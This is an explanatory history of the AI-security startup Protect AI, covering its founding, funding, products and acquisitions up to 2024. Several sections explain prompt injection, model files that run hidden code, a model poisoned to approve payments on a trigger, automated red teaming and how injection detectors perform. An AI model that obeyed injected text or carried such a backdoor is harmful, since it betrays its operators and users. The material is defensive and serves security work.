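# Protect AI before its sale to Palo Alto Networks: founding, funding and leadership, 2022 to 2025

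## The founders, the first investment and the public launch, 2021 to 2022

Protect AI was a Seattle cybersecurity company that sold tools for securing machine-learning systems, such as those used for fraud detection, product recommendations and chatbots. Ian Swanson, Daryan Dehghanpisheh and Badar Ahmed founded it in 2022. The company said it had raised $108.5 million from investors by the summer of 2024. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, according to *Protect AI IPO*, a profile on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

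Most published information about Protect AI's first year, including the story of its founding, comes from the company or its investors. The two fullest versions of the founding story disagree on small points.

### What the company set out to protect

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A data scientist collects data (say, a bank's past card payments, each marked legitimate or fraudulent), then cleans and explores it in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code, charts and text. The code uses open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions that anyone can download. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well enough. The data scientist then saves the result as a model file that other people can load. Many teams start from somebody else's model file instead of training their own.

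The machine-learning supply chain consists of data, notebooks, libraries and model files, each of which can fail in its own way. An attacker can plant false examples in the data, a library can carry a known flaw, and some model-file formats can run code on the computer that opens them. Salesforce Ventures, a later investor, made the case for a specialist company in *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023), arguing that building a model involves more than code, so security tools made for ordinary software miss part of the process.

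Young companies like Protect AI usually fund themselves by selling shares to venture capital funds in successive rounds. They raise a seed round when they have little more than a team and an idea, a Series A once they have a product, and a Series B to expand. The fund that leads a round often takes a board seat, which gives it a vote on large decisions such as replacing the chief executive or selling the company. Each round also sets a value for the company. If both sides agree that a company is worth $40 million and investors pay $10 million for new shares, the pre-money valuation is $40 million, the post-money valuation is $50 million, and the new investors own a fifth of the company.

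### The founders

Swanson had already sold two companies. The first, Sometrics, was founded in 2007 and ran payments and virtual currency inside online games. It operated in 450 games when American Express bought it in 2011, according to VentureBeat. American Express confirmed a price of $30 million, according to American Banker's *Amex Buys Virtual Currency Firm Sometrics for $30M*. The second, DataScience.com, sold a shared workspace for data-science teams' tools, projects and computing resources. Oracle (2018) announced its purchase of the company on 16 May 2018. socalTECH's *DataScience.com Acquired By Oracle* (2018) lists Pelion Venture Partners, which later invested in Protect AI, among DataScience.com's backers.

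Swanson stayed on at Oracle as vice president of machine learning and then moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Ian Swanson*, Palo Alto Networks' biography, describes the AWS job as leading "worldwide AI and ML". Salesforce Ventures says Swanson was responsible for go-to-market work, meaning sales and customers. That explains Swanson's claim, repeated at the launch, to have seen more than 100,000 customers put machine learning to use.

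Ahmed was the engineer among the three founders. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Badar Ahmed*, he built data systems at the California Institute of Technology for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He then led engineering at DataScience.com and, after the company was sold, became a director of engineering at Oracle Cloud. His teams there were responsible for products that included machine-learning notebooks and a catalogue of models, according to The Org's *Badar Ahmed*. Ahmed had therefore already built the kind of software that Protect AI's first product would inspect.

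A speaker profile of Dehghanpisheh on the conference site Sched lists more than twelve years at the chipmaker Intel, a senior post at the New York Stock Exchange, and another at the property developer Howard Hughes Corporation, where Dehghanpisheh built a system for pricing assets that rarely trade. At AWS, Dehghanpisheh worked with Swanson and ran the global team of solution architects for AI and machine learning, the engineers who help customers set up such systems.

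Protect AI's *About Us* lists Swanson as chief executive, Dehghanpisheh as president and Ahmed as chief technology officer, all three also with the title of founder. None of the earlier jobs in their biographies was in security. The founders knew how companies build and sell machine learning, and they brought in security expertise through advisers, investors and later hires.

### From a talk in Hawaii to a first cheque

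In 2021 Swanson spoke at a technology meetup in Hawaii, warning that investment in AI would set off a new contest between companies with valuable data and hackers who wanted it, and arguing that security teams would need new tools. The audience responded mostly with "shrugs and mumbles", according to Martin (2024) in *Forbes Cover Story on Ed for Midas Seed List 2024*. The exception was Ed Sim, founder of Boldstart Ventures, which specialises in backing founders before they have a business plan. The two talked outside on a hotel veranda. "I had nothing," Swanson told Forbes, but Sim proposed that they start the company anyway.

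Sim's own account is in Boldstart Ventures' *From Inception to AI security leader* (2025), a thread from the day the sale to Palo Alto Networks became public. It matches the Forbes account in substance. There was no slide deck or company name, and within an hour Sim had brought in a partner, Ellen Chisa, to brainstorm with them. In Forbes, Sim texted Swanson first, but Sim's thread has it the other way round. The thread also adds two facts that make the investment look less risky. Sim had known Swanson for over ten years, and when Boldstart committed, it asked only that Swanson find the right co-founder or co-founders. Swanson recruited Ahmed, a colleague from DataScience.com and Oracle, and Dehghanpisheh, a colleague from AWS.

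Sim placed the Hawaii conversation three and a half years before April 2025, which means about October 2021. The investor's timeline, Boldstart Ventures' *Protect AI*, dates the firm's first cheque to 25 March 2022. Martin's statement that Swanson had started the company "five months later" with a $13.5 million seed round fits the date of that cheque, though the public did not hear of the round until December. (Martin also dates the next round to December 2023, five months late, so the Forbes chronology needs some care.)

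Sources disagree on when Protect AI began. TechCrunch wrote in December 2022 that the three founders had launched it together "roughly a year ago", which points to late 2021. Salesforce Ventures and Forge both give 2022. The sources probably differ on what counts as the beginning, since people were working on the idea by the end of 2021 and funding arrived in March 2022. A certificate of incorporation would settle the legal date, but none of these accounts cites one for the founding. Forge estimates valuations from companies' certificates but gives only the year. The better-supported founding year is 2022, though the idea is a few months older.

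Sources also differ on who founded the company. An undated company profile titled *Protect AI* wrongly lists Diana Kelley as a founder with Swanson and Dehghanpisheh, and leaves out Ahmed. In July 2023, Salesforce Ventures called Kelley, a former Microsoft and IBM security executive, a "recent CISO hire" (chief information security officer). Protect AI's own page lists Kelley without the word "Founder".

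### The launch of December 2022

Protect AI made its plans public on 15 December 2022, after months of work without publicity. It announced $13.5 million in seed funding and a free first product called NB Defense. It also announced a name, MLSecOps (machine learning security operations), for the field it hoped to create, the practice of building security checks into every stage of making and running a model.

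Acrew Capital and Boldstart led the round together. Help Net Security's *Protect AI emerges from stealth and raises $13.5 million* also lists the funds Knollwood Capital, Pelion Ventures and Avisio Ventures, along with Shlomo Kramer, Nir Polak and Dimitri Sirota from the security industry. Mark Kraynak of Acrew and Ed Sim of Boldstart joined the board. Pelion had backed Swanson's previous company, and Sim sat on the board of BigID, a data-privacy company Sirota had founded. Pelion's and Sirota's investments therefore show confidence in Swanson and in Sim's judgement at least as much as an outside view of the market for AI security.

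Boldstart had also been an early investor in Snyk, which sells tools that let programmers find security flaws while they write code. In its launch-day post, *Protect AI* (2022), Boldstart Ventures presented the new company as the same idea applied to machine learning.

The company had only 15 employees and planned to hire two more by the end of the year, GeekWire reported. TechCrunch reported that it had no revenue yet. Swanson would not say how many customers it had, but claimed they included Fortune 500 companies in finance, healthcare and energy, among other industries.

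The company's valuation in the seed round is less clear than the amount it raised. Forge splits the money into two classes of shares, with $10.47 million at $1.63 a share and $3 million at $3.37 a share under the label "Series A-1". It gives a post-money valuation of $61.76 million for both. The $3.37 price is almost exactly 90% of the $3.75 that Forge lists as the share price in the 2023 Series A. The $3 million therefore probably came in under a convertible agreement, in which an investor pays at once and receives shares at a discount in the next round. If so, the $61.76 million valuation reflects a price from 2023. Applying the $1.63 price to the same number of shares gives a 2022 valuation of a little under $30 million.

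### What NB Defense looked for

Protect AI's first product dealt with Jupyter notebooks, the most common kind of notebook in data science. A user types code into a cell in a web browser. The browser passes the code to a server, which hands it to a separate process called a kernel to run, as NVIDIA explains in its developer guidance. The result appears under the cell and is saved with the notebook.

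This convenience encourages bad habits. In the launch-day post *Announcing NB Defense*, Protect AI's head of product, King (2022), admitted to several from earlier work at AWS, such as pasting a login token directly into a notebook or installing a package before the security team had approved it. Error messages in saved output can expose passwords or personal data even when the code looks clean. According to King, existing code scanners did not work on notebooks because they could not read a format that mixes code, formatted text and shell commands. Swanson was more cautious, telling TechCrunch that many existing scanners were incompatible.

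NB Defense made four checks and ran either as an extension inside the notebook program or as a command-line tool that scanned whole folders.

- **Secrets.** The tool searched both the code and the saved output for passwords, access keys and tokens. Protect AI's *Secrets Detection* lists 22 detectors, most of them tied to a particular service such as GitHub or Slack. Two look for any string that seems random, since keys usually do. They use Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character takes up. One letter repeated scores 0, while a string that uses all 16 hexadecimal digits equally scores 4. The default alarm is 3.0 for hexadecimal strings and 4.5 for strings in Base64, a 64-character encoding. A string must have at least 23 characters to score above 4.5, so shorter Base64 secrets have to trip one of the other detectors.
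- **Personal data.** On first use the tool downloaded a small language model that picked out personally identifiable information. The model ran on the user's own machine, so the data did not leave it.
- **Known vulnerabilities.** The tool worked out which packages a project used, and in which versions, and compared them with public records of security flaws. On the command line, Protect AI's *CVE Detection* notes, this works only for packages pinned to an exact version. A project that asks for "version 1.0 or later" gets no check.
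- **Licences.** The tool flagged any package whose licence was not on a list of accepted ones, as Protect AI's *License Detection* describes. This is a legal check more than a security one: some open-source licences place conditions on commercial products that use the code.

The command-line tool then wrote a report listing the file and cell of each leaked secret or piece of personal data. The user fixed the problems and scanned again. Teams could also set the scan to run automatically before anyone added a notebook to a shared code repository.

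The product relied on other companies' tools for much of its detection. Its secrets check is a wrapper around detect-secrets, an open-source library from the reviews company Yelp, and its vulnerability check uses Trivy, a scanner from the security company Aqua. Protect AI adapted such tools to work on notebooks, and largely acknowledged this in its launch announcement, which described the product as a "translation layer" for traditional security capabilities. Users at first needed a licence key, which the company sent by email. It later published the code as open source under the title Protect AI's *NB Defense*.

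Protect AI began with notebooks because, Swanson said, nearly all machine-learning code starts in one. The company counted more than 10 million notebooks on the public internet, with over 2 million added each year. It said it had scanned more than 1,000 public notebooks and found "many examples" of exposed secrets, leaked personal data and critical vulnerabilities, but the announcement gave no counts to show how common these problems were.

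TechCrunch was not convinced that the danger was urgent, because most notebooks are scratchpads out of public reach and there was no evidence of attacks at scale. It did cite the security firm Lightspin, which had found a way to run code in other customers' notebooks on an AWS service, and Aqua, which had shown that badly secured notebooks were open to ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. But these weaknesses were in the systems that host notebooks, and NB Defense, which scanned the notebooks' contents, would have done little about them. It also did not address the more exotic threats in Protect AI's own announcement, such as poisoned training data and model files that run hidden code, which were left to later products.

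Swanson, the chief executive, told GeekWire that one difficulty of being first would be convincing security executives that their existing tools did not work beyond traditional code. Dan Plastina, a former head of security services at AWS who advised the company, said in the launch announcement that scanning machine-learning code was "not yet a priority for most CISOs". OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the announcement, and the chatbot would soon change those priorities. Sim wrote in 2025 that Protect AI "had been quietly building for that moment", but the company's launch announcement did not mention chatbots.

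## The MLSecOps argument and the Series A, 2023

Protect AI raised its second round seven months after the launch. On 26 July 2023 it announced a $35 million Series A led by Evolution Equity Partners, which brought the total it had raised to $48.5 million. Evolution and Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, were new investors, and four of the seed investors took part again. The company had 25 employees and planned to have 40 by the end of the year, according to Wiggers (2023), in *Protect AI raises $35M to build a suite of AI-defending tools*. (Wiggers' article and the announcement by Salesforce Ventures both date from 26 July, which rules out the December date in Forbes.)

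Salesforce Ventures said it invested partly because demand had changed. It cited market research and calls with customers as evidence that chief information security officers had made machine-learning security a top-three budget priority "in recent months". ChatGPT's success makes such a shift plausible, but Salesforce Ventures published no survey figures and was justifying an investment it had just made.

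Wiggers was less convinced, and repeated TechCrunch's point from the launch that there was no evidence of large-scale attacks. Swanson thought such attacks were inevitable as finance and healthcare came to rely on AI. He also said the tech industry's slowdown had not reached security, but Wiggers pointed out that venture funding for security companies had just had its weakest quarter in a decade.

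### Radar, the MLSecOps community and huntr

The company's main product was now AI Radar, which produced a machine-learning bill of materials (MLBOM) for each model. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in a program and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a company can use its SBOMs to find which programs contain it. An MLBOM also lists the data used to train and test a model, the algorithm and the training steps. Swanson told Wiggers that Radar could search every MLBOM in a company to find which models had been built with vulnerable software. That search is similar to an SBOM lookup, except that it returns a list of models.

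Wiggers called Radar the company's flagship tool, but Salesforce Ventures called it "upcoming" the same day, so the investors were probably funding a product that few customers had used.

Protect AI also ran MLSecOps.com, which it described as a community site with a weekly podcast, learning resources and events (Protect AI, 2023). It later added a free training course on MLSecOps. The site and course taught the subject and promoted the company's term for the field.

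In August 2023 Protect AI bought huntr.dev, a bug-bounty site that paid outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Adam Nygate, founder of 418Sec, had started the site in 2020 to cover open-source software in general, and Protect AI put the site's network at more than 10,000 researchers. Protect AI announced the purchase on 8 August in a press release from Las Vegas, where the Black Hat security conference was under way. Huntr's migration notice confirms the month. Neither document gives a price.

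After the purchase, huntr stopped supporting projects unrelated to AI and advised their maintainers to save their data elsewhere, guaranteeing access only until 30 November. For AI projects, a bounty could be up to ten times higher if the flaw let an attacker read or change a model or its training data. The first contest offered $50,000 for flaws in Transformers, a popular library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

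The renamed huntr.com still paid for "traditional software vulnerabilities" if they affected AI systems, and the discovery Protect AI showcased was one of these. Its researchers had found a file-inclusion flaw in MLflow, a widely used program for managing models, that could give an attacker full access to a company's cloud account and the models stored there. Web developers have dealt with file inclusion for decades, but access to the models made this flaw valuable.

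### Swanson's testimony to Congress

Swanson argued for MLSecOps before a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity on 12 December 2023. The hearing was about what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, should do about AI after President Biden's executive order on AI that October.

In *Testimony of Ian Swanson*, Swanson (2023) argued that ordinary security controls do not cover some parts of AI development, and that organisations often do not know where those parts are. Swanson asked whether any business or agency could give the committee a full inventory of its models, including the stage each had reached, the data it processed and the people involved. In the spoken version, Swanson answered, "Likely not." Many of these models also depend on the same open-source components, so one compromised component could reach many organisations. Swanson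 compared the danger to SolarWinds, the 2020 attack in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software and used it to enter US agencies and companies.

Swanson also compared AI to a cake, telling the committee that nobody would eat a slice without knowing the baker, the ingredients or the recipe, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

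Swanson wanted makers and users of AI to be required to "see, know, and manage" their risks. Seeing meant using systems that show what is inside a company's models and AI applications. Knowing meant making an MLBOM and scanning models and tools for flaws. Managing meant written policies, an incident response plan, and human checks. Protect AI had used the same three verbs to advertise its products in the huntr announcement four months earlier.

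The testimony ended with three requests:

- **An MLBOM standard.** The government should develop one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because SBOMs did not adequately cover data, algorithms and training.
- **Protection for open-source AI software.** Federal agencies should follow common security rules when they use it or contribute to it. Congress should also widen Senate Bill 3050, which proposed bug bounties for large AI models used by the Defense Department, to cover all AI and machine-learning assets.
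- **A hearing for startups.** Congress should keep asking small technology companies for advice, so that large ones did not dominate the writing of AI rules.

Protect AI was a startup that sold MLBOM software and ran a bug-bounty site for AI, so it stood to gain from all three.

One statistic behind the request on open source changed each time the company used it. The huntr press release cited the software company Synopsys for the claim that nearly 80% of the *code* in AI and data projects relied on open-source components. In the written testimony, the company claimed that nearly 80% of such *systems* used open-source software, and at the hearing it claimed that 80% of AI's *components* were open source. Representative Laurel Lee then repeated the figure as the share of open-source software "at risk", and Swanson corrected her. The company's three versions measure different things, though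 all support the point that AI relies heavily on shared code.

### How a model file can run code

Model files are the clearest example of why Protect AI thought AI needed its own security tools. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, and a file containing only numbers could do little harm when opened. But many models come in pickle, a Python format that saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can tell Python to call a named function with particular inputs. Normally these calls rebuild the model, but a malicious file can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while the file is loading. The commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

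Other formats have similar weaknesses. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* explains that Keras, a library for building models, lets developers put their own code into a model as a "Lambda layer". Even a format that stores only numbers may not be safe. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* describes models whose accompanying settings can make a library called Hydra run code when the model loads.

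Protect AI released ModelScan, a free scanner for model files, in 2023. ModelScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions the file would call against a list of dangerous ones. It also reports Keras Lambda layers and certain custom operations in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. A scanner of this kind can miss dangerous functions that are not on its list, as well as code that an attacker has compressed or encoded. It may also flag a harmless model, since developers can have good reasons to include code.

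Suppose a bank downloads a public model for spotting fraudulent card payments. Its security team makes an ordinary SBOM, which lists the libraries needed to run the model. One library has a published flaw, so the team installs a corrected version. The SBOM doesn't show what the model file will do.

The team next runs ModelScan before anyone loads the file. If the file calls a function that runs system commands, the scan reports it and the bank can reject the model. A company can also automate this step. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) describes Guardian, a paid Protect AI product that scans a model before a user downloads it.

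The maker could also put no hidden code in the file but train the model on doctored examples, so that it approves any payment with a certain unusual combination of merchant and amount. ModelScan would not detect this fault, because it is in the model's numbers.

An MLBOM would record the model's source and version, along with whatever its publisher disclosed about the data and training. If researchers later find that the data was poisoned, the bank can look up every system that uses the model and withdraw it. The MLBOM would not reveal the poisoning before then, and it cannot list data that the publisher never named. To catch the doctored model earlier, the bank would have to test it on sample payments that include the right combination.

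### Where the other witnesses differed

Garbarino had opened the hearing with a different view from Swanson's. He said that "at its core, AI is software" and that CISA should build AI into its existing work rather than create new programmes for it. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, praised the agency for building on what already existed. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, led its report on the hearing with their shared position.

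Two of the other three witnesses at the hearing wanted CISA to work mainly through existing rules, though nobody accused Protect AI of selling ordinary security under a new name. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM also told the agency not to reinvent the wheel. But like Swanson, she wanted a record of where AI was in use, and she wrote that traditional security controls alone "may not be sufficient".

Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, Hitachi's data-storage subsidiary, saw no need for CISA to write its own framework for assessing AI when NIST already had one. But in written answers after the hearing, O'Neill recommended tracking where data came from, how it had changed, and which data trained and tested each model. This information makes up much of an MLBOM. O'Neill would have collected it under NIST's existing framework for secure software, so he and Swanson disagreed mainly about whether AI needed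 its own standard.

Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, a former security chief at Facebook, thought ransomware was the most urgent problem. Stamos said that American companies were paying ransomware gangs more than $2 billion a year and that mid-sized firms could not hire the experts they needed to defend themselves. Stamos expected AI to help those firms. Stamos wanted regulators to punish harmful effects, such as a discriminatory insurance decision, whether or not a company had used AI, because regulators could not foresee every use when writing rules for the underlying models. This fits poorly with Swanson's wish to require makers and users of AI to document their models, though Stamos agreed that open source had spread the technology well beyond a few large companies.

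Swanson answered the view that AI is software by arguing that it is "not just code" but also data and a complex development process, and so needs different tools. After the hearing, Garbarino asked Swanson in writing whether NIST's existing framework for AI risk was sufficient, a question central to the disagreement. The committee had not received an answer when it published the record.

Protect AI put its position more moderately in *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House. It said that AI systems were vulnerable "like any other software", but that traditional measures could not fully deal with threats such as model tampering and prompt injection.

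The submission's examples partly support the sceptics. They include poisoned packages in Python's public software library, leaked access tokens on Hugging Face, and a compromised component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. These are familiar kinds of security failure, and the company acknowledged that the poisoned packages did not specifically target AI models. The submission cited no real attack using poisoned training data, which an ordinary software scanner would miss, only a demonstration by researchers.

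Model files fall between the two positions. Programmers have long known that loading an untrusted saved object can run an attacker's code, and general security companies can learn to check new formats. VirusTotal (2025), a general malware-scanning service, announced in October that its results now appear on Hugging Face. But Protect AI was early to build scanners for several of the formats. Its claim that AI needs a separate discipline is stronger for data and training, but its 2023 products in those areas mostly kept records and could detect little.

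### What the scans of Hugging Face found

By January 2024 Protect AI had used ModelScan to check more than 400,000 models from Hugging Face. It found 3,354, less than 1%, that could run arbitrary code when loaded or used. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. In a post about the results, Protect AI said most of the misses occurred because Hugging Face's scanner checked pickle files but not other popular model formats, and warned that the existing checks gave users a false sense of security. The post also advertised Guardian.

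Some of the files were plainly dangerous. A model called "sentimentcheck" had a Lambda layer that contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it. Others had names such as "evil_test", which suggests someone was testing the scanners. Protect AI did not say how many of the 3,354 would have harmed a user.

Hugging Face and Protect AI became partners in October 2024, and Guardian's findings began to appear on model pages. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. The scans had flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, about seven per affected model. If each of those models had its own repository, the company had flagged 3.7% of repositories. The increase since 2024 does not show that attacks had become more common, because the scanner now covered more formats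 and kinds of threat.

The 2025 total also combined two grades of finding, "suspicious" and "unsafe". *ScanMe / Models*, a sample report from Palo Alto Networks, labels a Keras Lambda layer that can run code "suspicious" and uses "unsafe" where the scanner has detected arbitrary code execution. Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101* covers code in pickle files that runs on loading but that the company has not conclusively found to be malicious.

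Protect AI defended this caution by arguing that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Guardian therefore treated any arbitrary code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent". That rule is reasonable for a bank deciding which files to block, but it makes the total a poor estimate of the number of malicious models.

Mend warns in *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* that many of the reported problems may be unverified or false positives. Mend sells a competing check, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but Protect AI itself said it was working to reduce both false alarms and missed threats. Palo Alto Networks has kept the public database of results since buying the company, and its *Reporting New Threats* tells users how to dispute a finding.

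Huntr helped to improve the scanner. In October 2024 it began paying for reports of flaws in model-file formats, and by April 2025 it had received more than 200. One described a weakness in Keras that let a model run code despite the library's protections. Protect AI said that Guardian had warned Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public.

Outside evidence also shows that people upload malicious models. Writing about ModelScan for the security-training organisation SANS in February 2025, McRee cited the security company ReversingLabs' discovery of such models on Hugging Face. But Wiggers had objected in 2023 that there was no evidence of attacks on a mass scale, and Protect AI's scan reports do not provide that evidence because they count files rather than victims.

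## Two acquisitions and the Series B, 2024

Protect AI's scanners, ModelScan and Guardian, check a model file before anyone loads it, so they do not help a company that uses a model without having its file. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. The bank's software sends each customer's message to OpenAI and gets a reply, while the model stays on OpenAI's computers. The bank did not train the model, so it has no training notebook to scan, and a bill of materials for the model would contain little more than its name and version.

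Much of the risk in such a chatbot comes from the text it is given. A large language model (LLM) reads its operator's instructions and the user's message together and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes the model disregard the operator's instructions and perhaps reveal another customer's details. The attacker can type this text into the chat or, in an indirect injection, plant it in an email or web page that the model will read later. Data can also leak without an attacker, for example when an employee pastes customer records into a prompt.

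Protect AI already owned Rebuff, an open-source prompt-injection detector, but its paid products covered models only before they went into service. Radar listed a model's components and Guardian scanned its file, according to VentureBeat's *Protect AI expands efforts to secure LLMs with open source acquisition*. The company then bought a product to cover models in use.

### Laiyer AI and LLM Guard

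On 31 January 2024 Protect AI announced the purchase of Laiyer AI, a Berlin firm founded by Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk. The companies did not disclose the price. The deal added two employees, according to GeekWire's *Seattle startup Protect AI acquires Laiyer AI, makers of LLM Guard*. Laiyer's main asset was LLM Guard, a free tool that checks the text going into and out of an LLM.

LLM Guard is a collection of small programs called scanners, and an application's developer chooses which to run. If a customer gives the bank's chatbot a name and phone number, one scanner can replace both with placeholders and keep the originals in a store called a vault. Another looks for passwords and access keys, and a third scores the message for signs of prompt injection. The library then returns a cleaned version of the message, a pass-or-fail result and a score, according to VIPS's online guide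 *LLM Guard*. The bank's own code then either forwards the cleaned message or refuses it.

A second set of scanners can check the LLM's reply for problems such as malicious web addresses. The library can also put the customer's real details back into the reply. The customer gets a normal answer, and the LLM's provider never receives the name or number. Langfuse's *Security and Guardrails*, a guide from a maker of LLM monitoring software, uses LLM Guard in this way.

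Protect AI planned to keep the core of LLM Guard open source and sell an extended version. Dehghanpisheh told VentureBeat that this version would be called Laiyer AI and would add speed and features for large companies. Customers could also pay for support, according to Security Boulevard's *Protect AI Acquires Laiyer AI to Better Secure AI Models* (2024). By July, Protect AI was selling an LLM monitoring product called Layer. Its name and purpose suggest that it was the planned paid version, though the company did not explain the connection in its announcements that summer.

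The free version of LLM Guard had its final release in May 2025, two months before the sale to Palo Alto Networks closed, and the project is now archived, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a review on a software-security site.

Protect AI (2024) claimed in the subtitle of its purchase announcement that the open-source tool LLM Guard had more than 2.5 million downloads a month. Further down, it gave separate 30-day figures: 2.5 million downloads of Laiyer's models from Hugging Face, and just over 13,000 downloads of the LLM Guard library. In the subtitle, the company therefore credited the tool with downloads of the models, which developers can also use without it. Neither figure measures the number of users, since a server that downloads a model every time it restarts can add many downloads on its own.

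The second figure was a threefold cut in processing delay on ordinary processors (CPUs), which would spare customers the cost of graphics chips. The company did not say what baseline it used. It may have used an earlier version of its own models, in which case the figure does not show how LLM Guard compared with rival tools.

### How well the detector worked

The injection scanner is a small language model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa trained to label text as "injection" or "no injection". Anyone can download it, so outside researchers have tested it several times.

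Laiyer AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports 99.99% accuracy for the first version of the model. Protect AI retested that version on other data, and its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 94.8% accuracy. The second version scored 95.25% and caught 99.74% of injections.

Three outside tests of the second version used different kinds of text:

- Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words that are more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore". They had an LLM write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, then checked the sentences by hand. They took attacks and ordinary harmless text from existing collections.
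- Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, used 3,918 prompts, of which 2,070 were attacks. They added 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss subjects such as security or the design of AI instructions. When a second person relabelled 200 of these without seeing the original labels, the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.
- Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 samples in all. Some contained indirect injections, hidden in material such as emails and documents that an AI system processes.

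| Test | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Harmless text resembling attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 99.7% | about 9% | not reported |
| Li and Liu | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Shire and Kim | 85.8% | about 5% | 21.6% |
| Fomin | 8% (indirect only) | 4.2% | not reported |

(The two approximate figures are calculations from the other scores that the testers published.)

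The detector missed more attacks in every outside test than in the company's own. The 8% result is the most worrying because Protect AI had specifically warned about indirect injection when it announced the Laiyer purchase. Fomin works for Zenity, another security company, and Li and Liu were introducing a competing detector, so all three had some interest in a poor result. But Shire and Kim, who work at a university in Seoul, also found far more missed attacks than Protect AI had.

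False alarms can be just as serious for a business, because most messages are harmless. At Fomin's rate of 4.2%, a chatbot that received 10,000 harmless messages a day would block 420. The rates for text resembling attacks are much higher, but they come from deliberately difficult examples, and Shire and Kim warn that such rates do not predict how often a detector will fail in ordinary use. These rates matter most to companies whose users often write about computer security or whose programmers ask questions such as whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

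The detector was still better than most free alternatives in 2024. In Li and Liu's test, it correctly passed 57% of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words, while three others, including one from Meta, passed fewer than 6%.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. The researchers tested LLM Guard's injection scanner, which used the same model, on four collections of prompts. On the largest, 3,986 fairly conventional prompts, half of them attacks, it did about as well as the best detectors they had built. On the other three it did much worse than their best. One of these mixed 339 attacks with Li and Liu's 339 harmless sentences. When allowed to flag no more than 5% of the harmless sentences, the scanner caught about one attack. About 17 harmless sentences had scored higher than almost every attack,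 so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

The four studies tested only the free detector. Customers who paid for Layer may have had something better.

### SydeLabs and automated red teaming

On 31 July 2024, Protect AI announced that it had bought SydeLabs, whose software attacked LLM applications to find weaknesses before customers started using them. All nine SydeLabs employees joined Protect AI, according to GeekWire's *Protect AI makes another acquisition, swooping up security startup SydeLabs*. The price was again undisclosed.

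Ruchir Patwa and Ankita Kumari founded SydeLabs. FinSMEs, a site that covers startup funding, reported that Patwa, the chief executive, had led security teams at Google and at the Indian gaming company Mobile Premier League, and that Kumari had held senior product jobs. In March 2024 they announced a $2.5 million seed round led by RTP Global, with Picus Capital and several individual investors. HRNxt (2024) reported that these individuals included Sai Srinivas Kiran, a founder of Mobile Premier League. Protect AI bought SydeLabs four months after the announcement.

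Sources disagree on when and where SydeLabs started. SecurityWeek's *SydeLabs Emerges From Stealth Mode With $2.5 Million in Funding* gives 2023, while Inc42's *Former MPL Executives’ Startup SydeLabs Bags $2.5 Mn To Safeguard AI Adoption* gives early 2024. Protect AI said in July 2024 that SydeLabs was less than a year old. A founding date in the second half of 2023 fits that statement and most of the reports. SecurityWeek placed the company in San Francisco, but Protect AI and GeekWire placed it in Bangalore, where Protect AI planned to hire more people.

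SydeLabs' product, SydeBox, automated red teaming, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A human red team might spend days writing prompts to see whether a chatbot will reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules. SydeBox combined a library of attacks with an LLM agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. In tools of this kind, the library supplies known attacks that the tool can repeat after every change to the application, while the agent can read the application's replies and write new attacks based on them. The customer then gets a report of the weaknesses by type and can fix them before launch.

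Protect AI renamed the product Recon and said it covered six of the ten risks on a widely used list from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but did not say which six. It presented Recon and Layer as a pair, with Recon testing an application and Layer monitoring it in use. The announcement quoted one customer, Kiran Darisi of the software company AtomicWork, who said SydeBox had helped find and fix "security blindspots" before launch. The announcement gave no figures for how many weaknesses the tool found or missed.

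### Five products and the "only provider" claim

Recon brought the range to five products, up from one at the time of the Series A a year earlier. Guardian scanned models that customers had downloaded or built, and Radar combined bills of materials with rules that a company could set for its models. Recon attacked LLM applications to find their weaknesses, and Layer monitored and controlled them once they were running. Sightline was a feed of newly discovered flaws in AI software, drawn from the work of huntr's researchers, who by then numbered more than 15,000.

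Protect AI called itself "the only provider of end-to-end AI security solutions" in the SydeLabs announcement. In its Series B announcement the next day, it claimed only to have the "most comprehensive" such platform, which implies that there were others.

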